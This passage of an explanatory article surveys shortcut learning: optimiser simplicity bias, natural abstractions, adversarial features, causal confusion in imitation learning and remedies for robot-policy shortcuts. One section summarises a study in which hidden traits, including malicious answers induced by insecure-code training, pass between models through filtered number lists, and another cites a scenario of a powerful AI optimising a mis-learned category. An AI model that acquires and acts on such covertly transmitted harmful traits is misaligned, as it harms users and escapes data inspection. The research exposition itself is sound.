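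The optimiser also affects which cue a network comes to rely on. Ordinary gradient descent learns strong patterns faster because they produce larger updates. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update so that all its independent directions have the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon learns all patterns of a deep linear network at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first. With the starting value used above, it reaches the halfway point for a pattern of strength 1 after about 1.2 time units and for a pattern of strength 4 after about 2.6. These time units are not comparable with those of gradient descent.

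The researchers then trained two image classifiers on the same handwritten digits. Each picture contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. The network trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon-trained network did better, because the network trained with gradient descent now learned the pixel first.

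Another of their experiments resembles a crossed test. A network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to send the answer to one of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. A network trained with gradient descent also handled the other 35 correctly. A network trained with simplified Muon reached an equally low training error, but it had memorised the 14 combinations and failed on the rest.

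Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that this depends partly on how many examples go into each update. Small batches make updates noisy. When a lot of noise is added to a small positive number, the result is positive only slightly more often than negative, and the difference is proportional to the number. Over many noisy updates, Muon therefore recovers some of the information about strength that its rescaling removes. In their analysis, the network again learns strong patterns first, and in their experiments, vision and language models trained with smaller batches had simpler internal representations. Noise may not always be enough, since the network that memorised 14 combinations was also trained on batches.

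Architecture also affects simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers, the type of network used in language models and most VLAs, have such a strong simplicity bias that they fail to learn the correct rule from some noisy datasets. The bias therefore depends on the network, optimiser and dataset together, and results from one combination may not hold for another.

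### Categories that people take for granted

The results so far concern cues that researchers have already named, such as a digit or a background. A network could also group things in ways that people have no name for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made an early argument of this kind in *Magical Categories* (2008). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness the goal of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a category learned from smiling faces might also include tiny molecular models of smiling faces, and that a powerful machine could fill the world with them. People see at once that Hibbard did not mean this because they draw on everything they value about happiness, not all of which is contained in a collection of photographs.

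The argument shows that the examples permit a bad category, but not that a network would learn it. Training data now also include a great deal of text about happiness, and a language model trained on that text can explain why a molecular smile does not count as happiness. This only partly answers the objection, because a system may encode the right category and still act on a different one. Yudkowsky was concerned with the category that controls what a machine does, especially in situations that only a powerful machine could bring about.

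In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provided experimental evidence that networks use regularities people cannot see. They started from the discovery that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make a network give a confident wrong answer. For images x in two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst possible small change to each image. They call useful features that are not robustly useful non-robust.

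To test whether such features carry real information, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10 and picked a wrong class for each. They changed each photograph imperceptibly until an existing network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

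To a person, the training images would look mislabeled. The new network still classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly when the wrong labels had been picked at random. In a harder version, each class was always given the same wrong label, so all dogs, for example, were labeled as one other animal or object. A network that relied on what people can see in the images would then give wrong answers, but this one got 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the invisible changes, and these must correspond to something that also distinguishes real dogs from real cats.

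Later work limited the conclusion. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed invisible changes to images that fooled one network, but a new network trained on the changed images learned almost nothing from them, so some adversarial examples are only flaws of a particular network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels. The features may therefore depend on the training task as well as on the images.

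### The case for shared categories

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued the opposite. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, is that the structure of the physical world makes certain summaries useful and that many kinds of learner will find them. For example, a gas's temperature and pressure affect objects far away, but almost nothing about the individual movements of its molecules does. Any system that has to predict the gas's effects on its surroundings therefore benefits from representing temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects the same to hold for many everyday concepts, such as trees.

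He and David Lorell turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). Suppose two learners make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden quantities. The first learner's quantity, A, can be worked out from either observation alone. The second learner's quantity, B, accounts for everything the observations have in common, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once B is known. Then B determines A. Once B is known, the values of A computed from X₁ and from X₂ are independent of each other but always agree, which is possible only if neither varies.

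For example, after thousands of tosses of a biased coin, either half of the results reveals the bias almost exactly, so any other complete explanation of what the halves have in common must contain the bias too. The theorem also has a version for such approximate cases. However, it assumes that the learners already agree in their predictions, even about situations that neither has encountered. Two robot policies with equal test scores may not meet this condition. The theorem also does not establish which human concepts have the required property. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the research programme in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and criticised its lack of experiments and the gap between its theorems and its broader claims.

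A related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), has been studied more in experiments. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. To compare two networks, the researchers gave both the same items and listed each item's nearest neighbours in each network's internal representations. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when one received captions and the other the matching pictures. However, the highest scores between language and vision models were about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that indicates substantial agreement.

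Two later tests suggest different amounts of shared structure. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples. The translated representations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones (1 means they point in the same direction). This is strong evidence of shared structure, but all the models had learned from human writing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Image and text networks still showed significant agreement on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

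Different networks can also share a regularity that no person sees. For example, the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues discovered transferred from one network to another.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

A learner may predict well without representing the world as a scientist would. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted a planet's next positions from its earlier ones almost perfectly. All these paths follow Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

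The researchers tested whether the transformer had learned anything like this law by training it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that already represented the forces should need few examples for this, but the transformer's predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces, and found a physically meaningless one that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The same search recovers Newton's law when given the true forces.

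The team also tested models trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. These models tended to treat two boards as the same if both allowed the same legal next moves. The other differences between such boards don't matter for predicting the next legal move, but a player would need to tell the boards apart because they can lead to different games.

These tests measure what a model readily applies to a new task. The transformer might have encoded the forces in a form that brief further training could not draw on, just as a weak probe can miss information. But a developer who hopes to adapt a model to new tasks gets limited value from knowledge the model cannot readily apply. Training a robot policy to predict movements likewise favors merging situations that call for the same next action, even when a person would consider them different.

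### Traits hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a regularity that one network can learn from another's output only if the two have a common origin. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numerical, then trained a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

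A harmful trait also passed on this way. The researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while the original almost never did. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. A different model reading the same numbers did not pick up the preference for owls, so the numbers probably don't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode.

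A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose the first model, the teacher, has changed its parameters by a small amount Δ_T. The second, the student, still has the original parameters and takes one training step to imitate the teacher's output on some input. For a squared-error loss, its parameters change by

$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

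The matrix J describes how the output on this input responds to each parameter, and η is the step size. The second expression cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind. They also trained a small network on images of random noise to imitate those of its teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits. The network learned to recognise over half of a set of handwritten digits, as long as it started with the same parameters as its teacher.

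The calculation covers only one small step, but the language models took many. Even so, the experiments show that a person who inspects a dataset cannot always tell what a network will learn from it.

### When learned and human categories coincide

The 2018 theory from Saxe and colleagues also gives a condition for a network to learn a category at all. Suppose a dataset has N_o objects and N_f properties, and a category consists of K_o objects that tend to share K_f properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The category's coherence is

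$$\mathcal C=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

A deep linear network learns a category only if the category's coherence is above 1, and learns it better as the coherence rises. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 properties and a first fraction equal to 1, a category of 40 objects that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. If the category instead has 30 objects that share 30 properties, the coherence is 0.71 and the network does not learn it.

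Dogs form a coherent category because they share many properties that other things lack. "Red things that cannot swim" is just as well defined, but its members have little else in common. People and networks should both find coherent categories easier to learn, so they are most likely to agree on these. They may still differ in which level of category comes first. People usually name things at a middle level, such as "bird", faster than at the level of "animal" or "robin". For ordinary tree-like data, the theory predicts that the broadest categories come first, and that a middle level does so only if its categories are unusually different from one another.

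A category's coherence depends on which properties the network has to predict. The difference between a sponge and a bread roll changes many of the words a captioning model has to predict. A robot policy has to predict movements, and if people grasp both objects in the same way, the difference barely affects the demonstrated movements. The policy may then treat them as one category, which becomes a problem when someone asks for the sponge and both are on the table. A pretrained backbone can supply the distinction, but the demonstrations still have to include cases where the right movement depends on it.

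Matching human categories also requires examples in which the human category and competing features imply different labels. These examples are easiest to collect when the competing feature is visible, like a background or a lamp, and much harder to design when people cannot see it.

Learned categories are least likely to match human ones that depend on people's purposes. "Things the owner would mind breaking" may include a chipped mug and exclude a new one, and a mug's shape and material don't determine whether it belongs. A model can learn a lot about such preferences in general from text, but not which mug was a present. A policy can't learn the difference from recordings of demonstrations either if people always handled both mugs with the same care.

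## How robot demonstrations tie the task to irrelevant cues

Recording a robot demonstration takes a person, a robot and a prepared scene, so laboratories tend to fix the cameras, set out a few objects and record the same tasks many times. As a result, the table, lighting and camera angle are correlated with the task. When developers pool recordings from many laboratories, a model can use the surroundings to predict the task. The person's movements are a second source of misleading cues, because they change what the cameras and joint sensors record next.

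### A large pool of small, separate collections

Xing and colleagues examined a selection of 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment that several policies had trained on. They used pretrained networks to turn the first camera image of each recording into a list of numbers, scaled so that similar images lie close together. They then measured the diversity of a dataset D as

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb E_{x,y\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]}$$

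Here x and y are the images from two randomly chosen recordings, and t, which the researchers set to 20, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If all the images in a dataset are about 0.1 apart, the diversity is about 1.2, and if they are about 0.5 apart, it is about 148. A second measure, disparity, compares images from different datasets in the same way.

The robot datasets were far less diverse than the collections that developers use to train vision models. Even DROID, which was deliberately varied, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Most of the datasets contained fewer than ten distinct tasks. They also had little in common, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one dataset, and only 3.7% of dataset pairs shared any task. When the researchers drew a map of the images, ordinary photo collections overlapped,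 while the robot datasets formed separate clusters.

Fragmentation may explain why the policies went for a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task comes from a dataset called Bridge, and the can task occurs only in another, RT-1. Each dataset has its own robot and surroundings, so a policy can tell them apart by appearance alone. The instructions are less distinctive, because laboratories use similar phrases for picking up, placing and opening things. The researchers measured larger differences between the datasets' images than between their instructions, and networks tend to learn large differences first. This fits the policies' behaviour, but the study does not identify which part of the image led them to the can.

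Some datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and these changes coincided with changes of task. Another, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of separate scenes with a different task in each. In Language Table, by contrast, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so a policy could not use it to predict the task.

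### How much the viewpoint reveals

To see how fragmentation creates a shortcut, Xing and colleagues considered a pool of two equally large datasets. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the object's position, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each dataset, u and v are independent, but the two datasets share no positions and no viewpoints. The researchers measured the connection between the factors by their normalised mutual information:

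$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor's value, and I is the number of bits you learn about one factor from knowing the other. C is the sum of four entropies, one for each factor in each dataset. The normalised value runs from 0, when the factors are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

The viewpoint identifies which of the two datasets a recording belongs to, which is one bit, and gives no further information about the position, so I = 1. Specifying a position takes one bit for the dataset plus the average entropy within the datasets, and the same is true of the viewpoint. H(u) + H(v) is therefore 2 + C/2, which gives the formula 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

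If each dataset has a single position and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the normalised information is 1, so a policy can infer the position from the viewpoint alone. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints in each dataset, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is 4/12, or 0.33. The viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the position, because it identifies which dataset the recording came from. But specifying one of the eight positions across the two datasets takes three bits, so with this added variety a policy that relies on the viewpoint alone can no longer reproduce the recorded movements.

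Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO with the swapped pairings of viewpoint and position described earlier. In every task, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting position differed between tasks. They trained two models from scratch, a small VLA called MiniVLA and an image-only policy called Diffusion Policy, and fine-tuned π0. People scored each rollout 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even unsuccessfully. The shortcut score is the average of these ratings.

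All three policies relied less on the shortcut when each dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two ranges moved closer together. They also began to succeed on some of the swapped pairings, where they had always failed before. π0 had learned the shortcut despite being pretrained on large robot datasets. The shortcut score started to fall before the success rate rose, so a policy can stop following the wrong cue and still be unable to do the task. More starting positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. The researchers attribute this difference to Diffusion Policy's lack of an instruction.

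### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues then reproduced the problem on a small scale with a real arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate, using only the left camera, and 20 of the instruction to put a snack bag on the plate, using only the right camera. Both bags lay on the table each time. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 tended to ignore the instruction and pick up the bag that had been paired with the camera in use.

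In an experiment with this design, researchers added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. They also tried a version without new recordings, in which an image-generation model redrew each picture as it would look from the other camera.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Added third object, both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
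| Added computer-generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The researchers call the recordings of the third object a bridge because they connect the two datasets. Suppose the four pairs of viewpoint and object are equally frequent. The third object then appears in half of the recordings, equally often from both viewpoints, while each of the other objects appears from only one. The mutual information I therefore falls to 0.5 bits. The entropy is 1.5 bits for the object and 1 bit for the viewpoint, so the normalised information between them, which was 1 before the addition, is now 2 × 0.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.4.

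The bridge demonstrations don't show the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. A policy could therefore still fit all the data with a more complicated shortcut, in which it picks up the third object if the instruction names it and otherwise chooses based on the camera viewpoint. The policy evidently did not learn this rule, perhaps because once it had to read the instruction for one object, reading it for all three was easier to learn. The experiment had only about ten trials per condition, and the published comparison has no control that adds the same number of demonstrations without connecting the viewpoints. The improvement in success is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the extra data.

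The researchers also derived an upper limit on the normalised information for datasets that overlap. This limit falls to zero when both datasets contain all the same positions and viewpoints, but one step of the proof requires each shared value to be equally common in both. Suppose one laboratory puts the cup on the left in 90% of its recordings and independently uses the left camera in 90%, while another does the same with the right position and the right camera. Every combination occurs in both laboratories, yet the normalised information in the pooled data is 0.32. Developers who want to remove a connection therefore need to balance how often the combinations occur, not just include each one.

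### When more viewpoints make things worse

Adding variety can also strengthen a shortcut. In another LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

For example, suppose there are ten equally common tasks, and five are filmed from one viewpoint and five from another. The viewpoint gives one of the log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits needed to specify the task, so the normalised information is 2/(3.32 + 1), or 0.46. If each task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint gives all 3.32 bits and the normalised information is 1. This second dataset is effectively ten small datasets with one task each, although a simple count of viewpoints would rate it five times as diverse as the first.

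Developers would need to film each task from several viewpoints. Varying every factor at once is rarely practical, so Xing and colleagues recommend fixing some factors and varying the important ones independently. They point out that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely stopped using Open X-Embodiment and collected data in this more controlled way. That is consistent with their explanation, although those models also differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

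### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Some irrelevant cues, such as the camera viewpoint, are set before the demonstration starts, while others arise from the demonstration itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. One version receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, and another receives the same picture with the dashboard hidden. Both match the recordings well, but only the version with the hidden dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the version that receives the full picture has learned to brake when the light is on.

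This is causal confusion, in which the imitator treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. The brake light predicts braking because drivers brake for more than an instant, so when the light is on, the driver will probably still be braking a moment later. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of both the braking and the light, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

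Suppose the camera takes ten pictures per second, and in one minute of driving the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is wrong in the first picture of the stop, when the light has not yet come on, and in the first picture afterwards, when it has not yet gone off. It agrees with the driver in the other 598 of 600 pictures, or 99.7%. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because its light comes on only after braking begins. The picture in which braking starts matters most, but it has almost no weight in the average because it is only one of 600.

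To test how common the problem is, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as extra information. In three Atari games they printed it as a small symbol on the screen, and in two simulated control tasks they added it to the list of inputs. Comparison policies received the unaltered game screens, or random noise in place of the previous action. All the policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When the policies acted on their own, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the held-out recordings more accurately but scored lower in play.

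Published results on simulated driving show the same pattern. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not. When driving, however, it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had almost twice as many collisions on average, though the numbers varied widely between runs. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because it would have made the predictions on held-out recordings worse.

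A related failure is the inertia problem, which *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tries to fix. A car that is stopped in one frame is usually stopped in the next, so a policy can learn to keep the car stopped because it is already stopped.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by experiment. Switching the brake light on and off by hand would not change the driver's behaviour, which would show that the light is not a cause. Their method first trains one network to act with any subset of the inputs hidden. It then looks for the best subset, either by letting the network act and measuring its success or by asking an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or over a billion for 30 inputs. The method estimates a score for each input to avoid trying every subset, but *Causal Imitative Model*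 still criticises it for requiring computation that grows exponentially. The method also requires inputs that correspond to separate things in the world. A camera image is a grid of pixels, so it must first be divided into things such as a brake light, a pedestrian and a road.

### How small errors compound

Even when a policy relies on the right cues, its errors can compound. If a robot arm moves slightly too far, the next camera image differs a little from any in the demonstrations. The policy is less accurate on such images, so its next error is likely to be larger.

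Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with average probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and that a task takes T steps. If each step costs at most 1, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^2\varepsilon$$

J is the expected total cost, π* is the expert and π̂ is the imitator. For example, an imitator might have an error rate of 0.001 on a 100-step task, where each wrong action has a cost of 1 and the expert makes no mistakes. If errors did not affect later steps, the imitator would make 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on average. If they do, the bound allows an average of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes.

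The bound describes the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake. The expected number of failed steps reaches 10 if all the risk falls on the first step, because the policy then has a 10% chance of failing all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the expected number is about 5, since the first mistake comes halfway through on average. In many robot tasks, recovery is possible. A policy that misses a cup can try again if its training has prepared it for an arm that is next to a cup and holding nothing.

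Causal confusion makes it harder for a policy to recover from a mistake, because the mistake can produce the misleading cue. If a driving policy has learned to use the car's brake light as its cue to brake, failing to brake keeps the light off, and the policy keeps driving.

### Fresh labels from the expert

A widely used remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. Developers train a policy on demonstrations and let it act. The expert then supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reached. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain, and repeat. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited number of further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square.

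The new examples also contradict the brake-light rule. When the confused policy drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the expert labels the situation "brake". The original recordings contained this combination only at the first moment of each stop, but DAgger adds many more examples of it.

DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and a setting where the policy can make mistakes. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy would create. They report resolving the confusion with far fewer queries than DAgger needed by asking the expert only about situations where their candidate policies disagreed.

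### Lifting an empty gripper

Robot policies often receive the arm's joint positions, which reflect its recent actions. A closed gripper, for example, indicates that the policy has just tried to grasp something. In nearly all successful demonstrations, the arm lifts after the gripper closes.

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested whether the robot policy π0.5 lifts the arm only after grasping an object. They fine-tuned it to put objects in containers and then arranged for the gripper to close on nothing. The arm still lifted in 82% of 50 trials. It lifted in 94% of trials when the gripper held an object, so the outcome of the grasp made little difference. The researchers call this motor inertia. The test shows that the policy did not respond properly to an empty gripper, but not whether the lift depended on the gripper's position, the image or something else.

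Their explanation uses mutual information. Let d be the decision to make, s the shortcut and e the evidence that ought to determine the decision. The evidence can teach a policy something only if it adds information once the shortcut is known:

$$I(d;e\mid s)=I(d;e)-R$$

R is the information about the decision that the evidence and the shortcut both provide. The left side can be close to zero for two reasons. The evidence and the shortcut may always agree, as when the instructed object is also the one that fills the wrist camera's view. Or the decision may never vary. If every closed gripper in the data is followed by a lift, there is nothing for the evidence to predict.

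More demonstrations of the same kind do little to correct either error. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 125 to 1,000, success on the ordinary task rose from 30% to 48%. But the policy's rate of lifting after an empty grasp fell only from 86% to 80%, and its rate of reaching for a distracting object near the wrist camera fell only from 74% to 66%.

Adding a different kind of recording had a larger effect. The researchers cut random movements and failed attempts into short segments and labelled each with what the arm actually did. Part of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might become an example of "move the empty gripper left and open it". Adding these segments reduced lifts after empty grasps from 82% to 44%. Combined with two other changes to the training data, it reduced them to 24%, while the arm still lifted objects it was holding in 92% of trials.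 The equation implies that new labels cannot create an example of the arm reopening the gripper and trying again if no recording shows it doing so.

### Altering the recordings

Developers often cannot record new demonstrations, so many remedies change the images in existing ones. Besides generating new viewpoints, Xing and colleagues used software to swap objects between scenes. In a test with a banana and a watermelon, each originally filmed with its own camera and background, the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

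Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, generated whole videos. An image editor changes the background, lighting or texture in the first frame, and a video model then applies the new appearance to the rest of the recording and to the other camera views. The video model follows the outlines in the original video, so the recorded movements should still be correct. On a real robot, the method raised π0's success at picking up a toy in front of a new background from 5% to 85%, in 20 trials each. Success in familiar surroundings rose from 40% to 70%.

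Robustness varied with the amount of generated video, but did not consistently rise or fall as more was added. The researchers scored robustness by how closely a policy predicted recorded actions in altered scenes, with a deduction for worse predictions in familiar ones. The score was 60 with two generated videos for each real one, 37 with three, 54 with four and 42 with five. They interpret the drop at three as a point where the mixture becomes incoherent, and propose a way to predict it from the data before training. A single low value between two higher ones could also come from one unlucky training run. The researchers also warn that flaws in the generated videos can introduce new misleading cues. If the video model always blurs the edge of the table, for example, the policy might use the blur as a cue.

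Liu and colleagues altered the images more selectively, inserting a distracting object into the wrist camera's view but away from the gripper's path, so that the recorded movement remained correct. This alone reduced reaches for a distracting object from 68% to 36%. When they put the same objects anywhere in the view, including in the gripper's way, success on the ordinary task fell slightly below its original level, because the recorded movement was no longer always correct.

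They also tried removing the wrist camera altogether. The policy then reached for a distracting object in only 12% of trials, but its success on the ordinary task dropped from 42% to 26%, and its rate of selecting the instructed object fell from 88% to 48%. Withholding an input removes any useful information it carries along with the shortcut. Hiding the dashboard in the driving example was different, because the road remained visible and the dashboard contained nothing the driver needed.

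### Changing what the policy learns from them

Other remedies add a second objective to training instead of changing the recordings. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, had people mark the relevant objects and the robot's hand in a large collection of recordings. They then trained a small network to produce these markings, called masks, for new recordings and instructions. During fine-tuning, the second objective penalises differences between the mask and the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the image contributes to later calculations. When this objective conflicts with the goal of predicting actions, the method removes the conflicting part of the parameter update. The robot does not need the masks after training.

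Across eight simulated tasks with unrelated objects on the table, π0.5 succeeded 41% of the time on average after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the masks. On five real tasks, its average success rose from 27% to 53%. Most of these tests added distracting objects, so they show that the policy is harder to distract, but not that it would follow the instruction if a familiar viewpoint or object pointed to a different task. The attention measurements are also hard to interpret. Without the masks, attention overlapped poorly with the relevant regions in both familiar and altered scenes (0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the policy succeeded twice as often in the familiar ones. With the masks, the overlap rose above 0.9, but the extra objective trained the policy to increase it.

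In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove irrelevant information from the representation that determines the action. They first trained two encoders on altered videos. One learns to give the same output for a clip even when its viewpoint, background or image quality changes, while the other learns to recognise the change and ignore the clip's content. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few moments and bases its action partly on this prediction. Training also discourages the policy's representation of the current scene from containing what the second encoder detects.

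They used the test with swapped viewpoints from Xing and colleagues and compared several versions of the policy:

| Training objective | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.73 | 0 |
| Also predict the future with an ordinary video encoder | 0.65 | 0 |
| Also predict the future with the invariant encoder | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Full method | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Predicting the future did not help much by itself, since an ordinary encoder's description of the future includes the viewpoint. In a similar test on a real arm, the full method followed the instruction in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for the ordinary policy. A version that predicted the invariant description of the present did about as well, at 83%, so the invariance seems to matter more here than the prediction. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered scenes, the full method succeeded in 69% of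 attempts, compared with 38% for a policy trained on the same images without the new objectives, so exposure to altered images does not fully explain the method's success.

### What each remedy has to know

The remedies differ in how much developers must already know about the shortcut. The results in the table come from different tests, so their sizes cannot be compared.

| Remedy | What developers must specify | Reported change |
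|---|---|---|
| Bridge demonstrations (Xing and colleagues) | Which factors go together, and which new recordings would connect them | Shortcut score 0.6 to 0 |
| Generated backgrounds, lighting and textures (Tong and colleagues) | Which aspects of appearance do not matter | Success with a new background 5% to 85% |
| Distracting objects in the wrist view (Liu and colleagues) | That nearby objects attract the policy, and where an object can go without changing the correct movement | Reaches for a distractor 68% to 36% |
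| Masks (Sun and colleagues) | Which objects and regions matter for the task | Success with distractors on real tasks 27% to 53% |
| Invariant prediction (Kim and colleagues) | Which kinds of visual change leave the task the same | Shortcut score 0.73 to 0.05 |

Masks require the least knowledge of the shortcut, because people only have to mark what is relevant. They do not help when the misleading cue lies inside the relevant region. In the invented example of the sponge and the cup, people might mark both objects and the gripper as relevant, and a policy could attend to all three and still always reach for the object on the left. Masks also do not cover the instruction or the joint positions, so they do not address a policy that lifts an empty gripper.

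Invariant prediction covers whole families of visual change, and it also helped somewhat with changes outside those families. Kim and colleagues tested a real robot with moving shadows, changing backgrounds and foreground clutter, none of which had been used to train the encoders. The robot succeeded in 82% of attempts with invariant prediction, compared with 64% with the ordinary policy. But a visual property that is irrelevant in one task can be essential in another. A policy taught to ignore the background may also ignore a cabinet door that someone has left open. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that their method does not cover shortcuts based on the layout of objects, the wording of instructions or the demonstrator's habits.

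When an expert labels new situations that the policy reaches on its own, nobody has to guess which shortcut it learned, because its mistakes lead it to the situations where it fails. This works well for cues that depend on the robot's actions, such as a brake light or a closed gripper, but not for cues that stay the same whatever the robot does. If the camera is still always on the left when the tissue bag is present during the corrections, the policy makes no mistake for the expert to correct, and someone still has to think of moving the camera.

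## What robots can learn from web data and human video, and what both leave out

Collecting better robot recordings is slow, so developers also try to use knowledge from other sources. If fine-tuning preserves what the backbone learned about objects and words, and the policy uses it, then the policy needs demonstrations only to learn the movements, and a small number might be enough.

Pretraining does not guarantee that the policy will use this knowledge. In the tests by Xing and colleagues, π0 learned the viewpoint shortcut despite its pretrained backbone.

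### The same demonstrations, different backbones

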